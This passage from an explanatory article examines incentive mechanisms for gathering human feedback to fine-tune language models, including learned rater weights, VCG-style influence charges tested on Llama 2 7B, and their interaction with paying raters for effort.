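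Hao and Duan measure performance by regret, which is the collector's total squared error minus that of the best single rater. Over T rounds with N raters, they prove that

regret ≤ 3 × √(T × ln N / 2)

so the average regret per round approaches zero. With a plain average, it may not, because an accurate rater never gains weight. But the guarantee takes a long time to become useful. With 100 raters, the limit drops below 0.25 per round only after about 330 rounds, and the collector could achieve 0.25 by always stating 50%. If he updated weekly, as in one of their examples, that would take more than six years.

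In Hao and Duan's simulations, average regret fell towards zero under their rule but not under the mean or the median. The simulations used randomly generated rater preferences and correct answers, so they don't show how people would respond.

Hao and Duan also find that the median isn't truthful, unlike in the opening example, because their raters have a different goal. The three groups in that example wanted the result to be close to their own wishes, whereas Hao and Duan's raters want the collector to choose their report. If everyone else reports the same number, a rater has to report it too to have her report chosen, whatever she believes.

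A rater who cares about one topic could build up influence by reporting honestly on everything else, then use that influence when the topic comes up. With 50 comparisons in a round and an α of 0.12, shifting one report by 50 percentage points reduces her weight by only about 0.06% on average.

The method also works only if the truth is eventually known. That is a reasonable requirement for a forecast or a factual claim that someone later checks. But customers' choices show only what customers like, so the method would give less weight to an honest rater with unusual tastes. The method in *Users as Annotators* relies on known gaps between models, so it doesn't have to wait for the truth, but a rater could still choose sensibly on most questions and lie on a few.

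### Charging groups for their influence

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups that share a model, such as hospitals in one city or departments of one company. Each group reports its size and a reward model that represents its preferences. The provider trains the shared model to maximise the groups' total value, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the provider charges nothing, a group can usually gain by misreporting, for instance by understating how much it values the answers it likes least.

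Sun and colleagues charge each group for the loss its presence causes the others:

charge = others' best total value without the group − others' total value with it

Both totals include the penalty for changing the model. This extends the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, a standard rule from auction theory.

Return to the three groups that want 2, 5 and 6. Suppose each loses $1,000 times the square of the distance between the model and its wish, and ignore the penalty. The average, 4.33, then minimises the total loss, and the charges are:

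| What the group wants | Others' loss without it | Others' loss with it | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $500 | $3,222 | $2,722 |
| 5 | $8,000 | $8,222 | $222 |
| 6 | $4,500 | $5,889 | $1,389 |

If the first group reports 0, its own loss falls by $2,667 but its charge rises by $4,000. The collector can therefore use the average without giving anyone a reason to exaggerate.

Sun and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B and two simulated groups. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humour. A group could get a model it valued more by overstating its size or exaggerating its differences from the other group. But after subtracting the charges, a group did best by reporting honestly in every case they tried.

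Calculating the charges exactly requires an extra training run for each group. The provider can save money by using intermediate versions of the model, which weakens the guarantee of honesty, or by stopping the extra runs early, which can produce negative charges.

These costs are manageable for a few hospitals, which benefit from the model and have budgets to pay for it. With a thousand equally sized participants, the charge for someone who wants 2 when the others average 5.5 would be about $12, but the provider would need a thousand extra runs. Hired raters also expect to be paid rather than charged. The collector could deduct the charge from a fixed wage without changing the incentives. But he would still need to know how much each rater values the model's behaviour, and many may not care at all.

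### Combining these rules with pay for effort

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) discusses influence charges, strategyproof training and peer prediction together as ways to design feedback collection, but they solve different problems. The median and the influence charges rely on participants already knowing what they want, while peer prediction is meant to make raters do the work of finding out.

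The median can even weaken raters' incentive to work. In the opening example, any report below 5 has the same effect, so the first group has no reason to find out whether it wants 2 or 4. A collector who uses the median still has to pay for effort, which is safe if the pay doesn't depend on raters' tastes. Golden questions with clear answers meet this condition reasonably well.

Paying raters based on other raters' reports may lead them to lie, even if the training rule, such as the median, is strategyproof by itself. Under the bonus-penalty payment, for instance, a rater with unusual tastes earns more by hiding them. She has little reason to give up that money by reporting honestly, since one rater among hundreds rarely changes the median.

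Learned weights are easier to combine with pay because the collector can use the same squared error to set both a rater's weight and her bonus. Honest reporting then maximises both. A rater who wants to distort one topic can still do so if she accepts a slightly lower weight and bonus.

Charging raters for their influence on the model conflicts most directly with paying them for effort. A hospital that will use the model has a reason to pay to change it. But a hired rater who doesn't care how the model behaves can avoid the charge by reporting what she expects the other raters to say on average, and she may be able to guess that without reading the answers.
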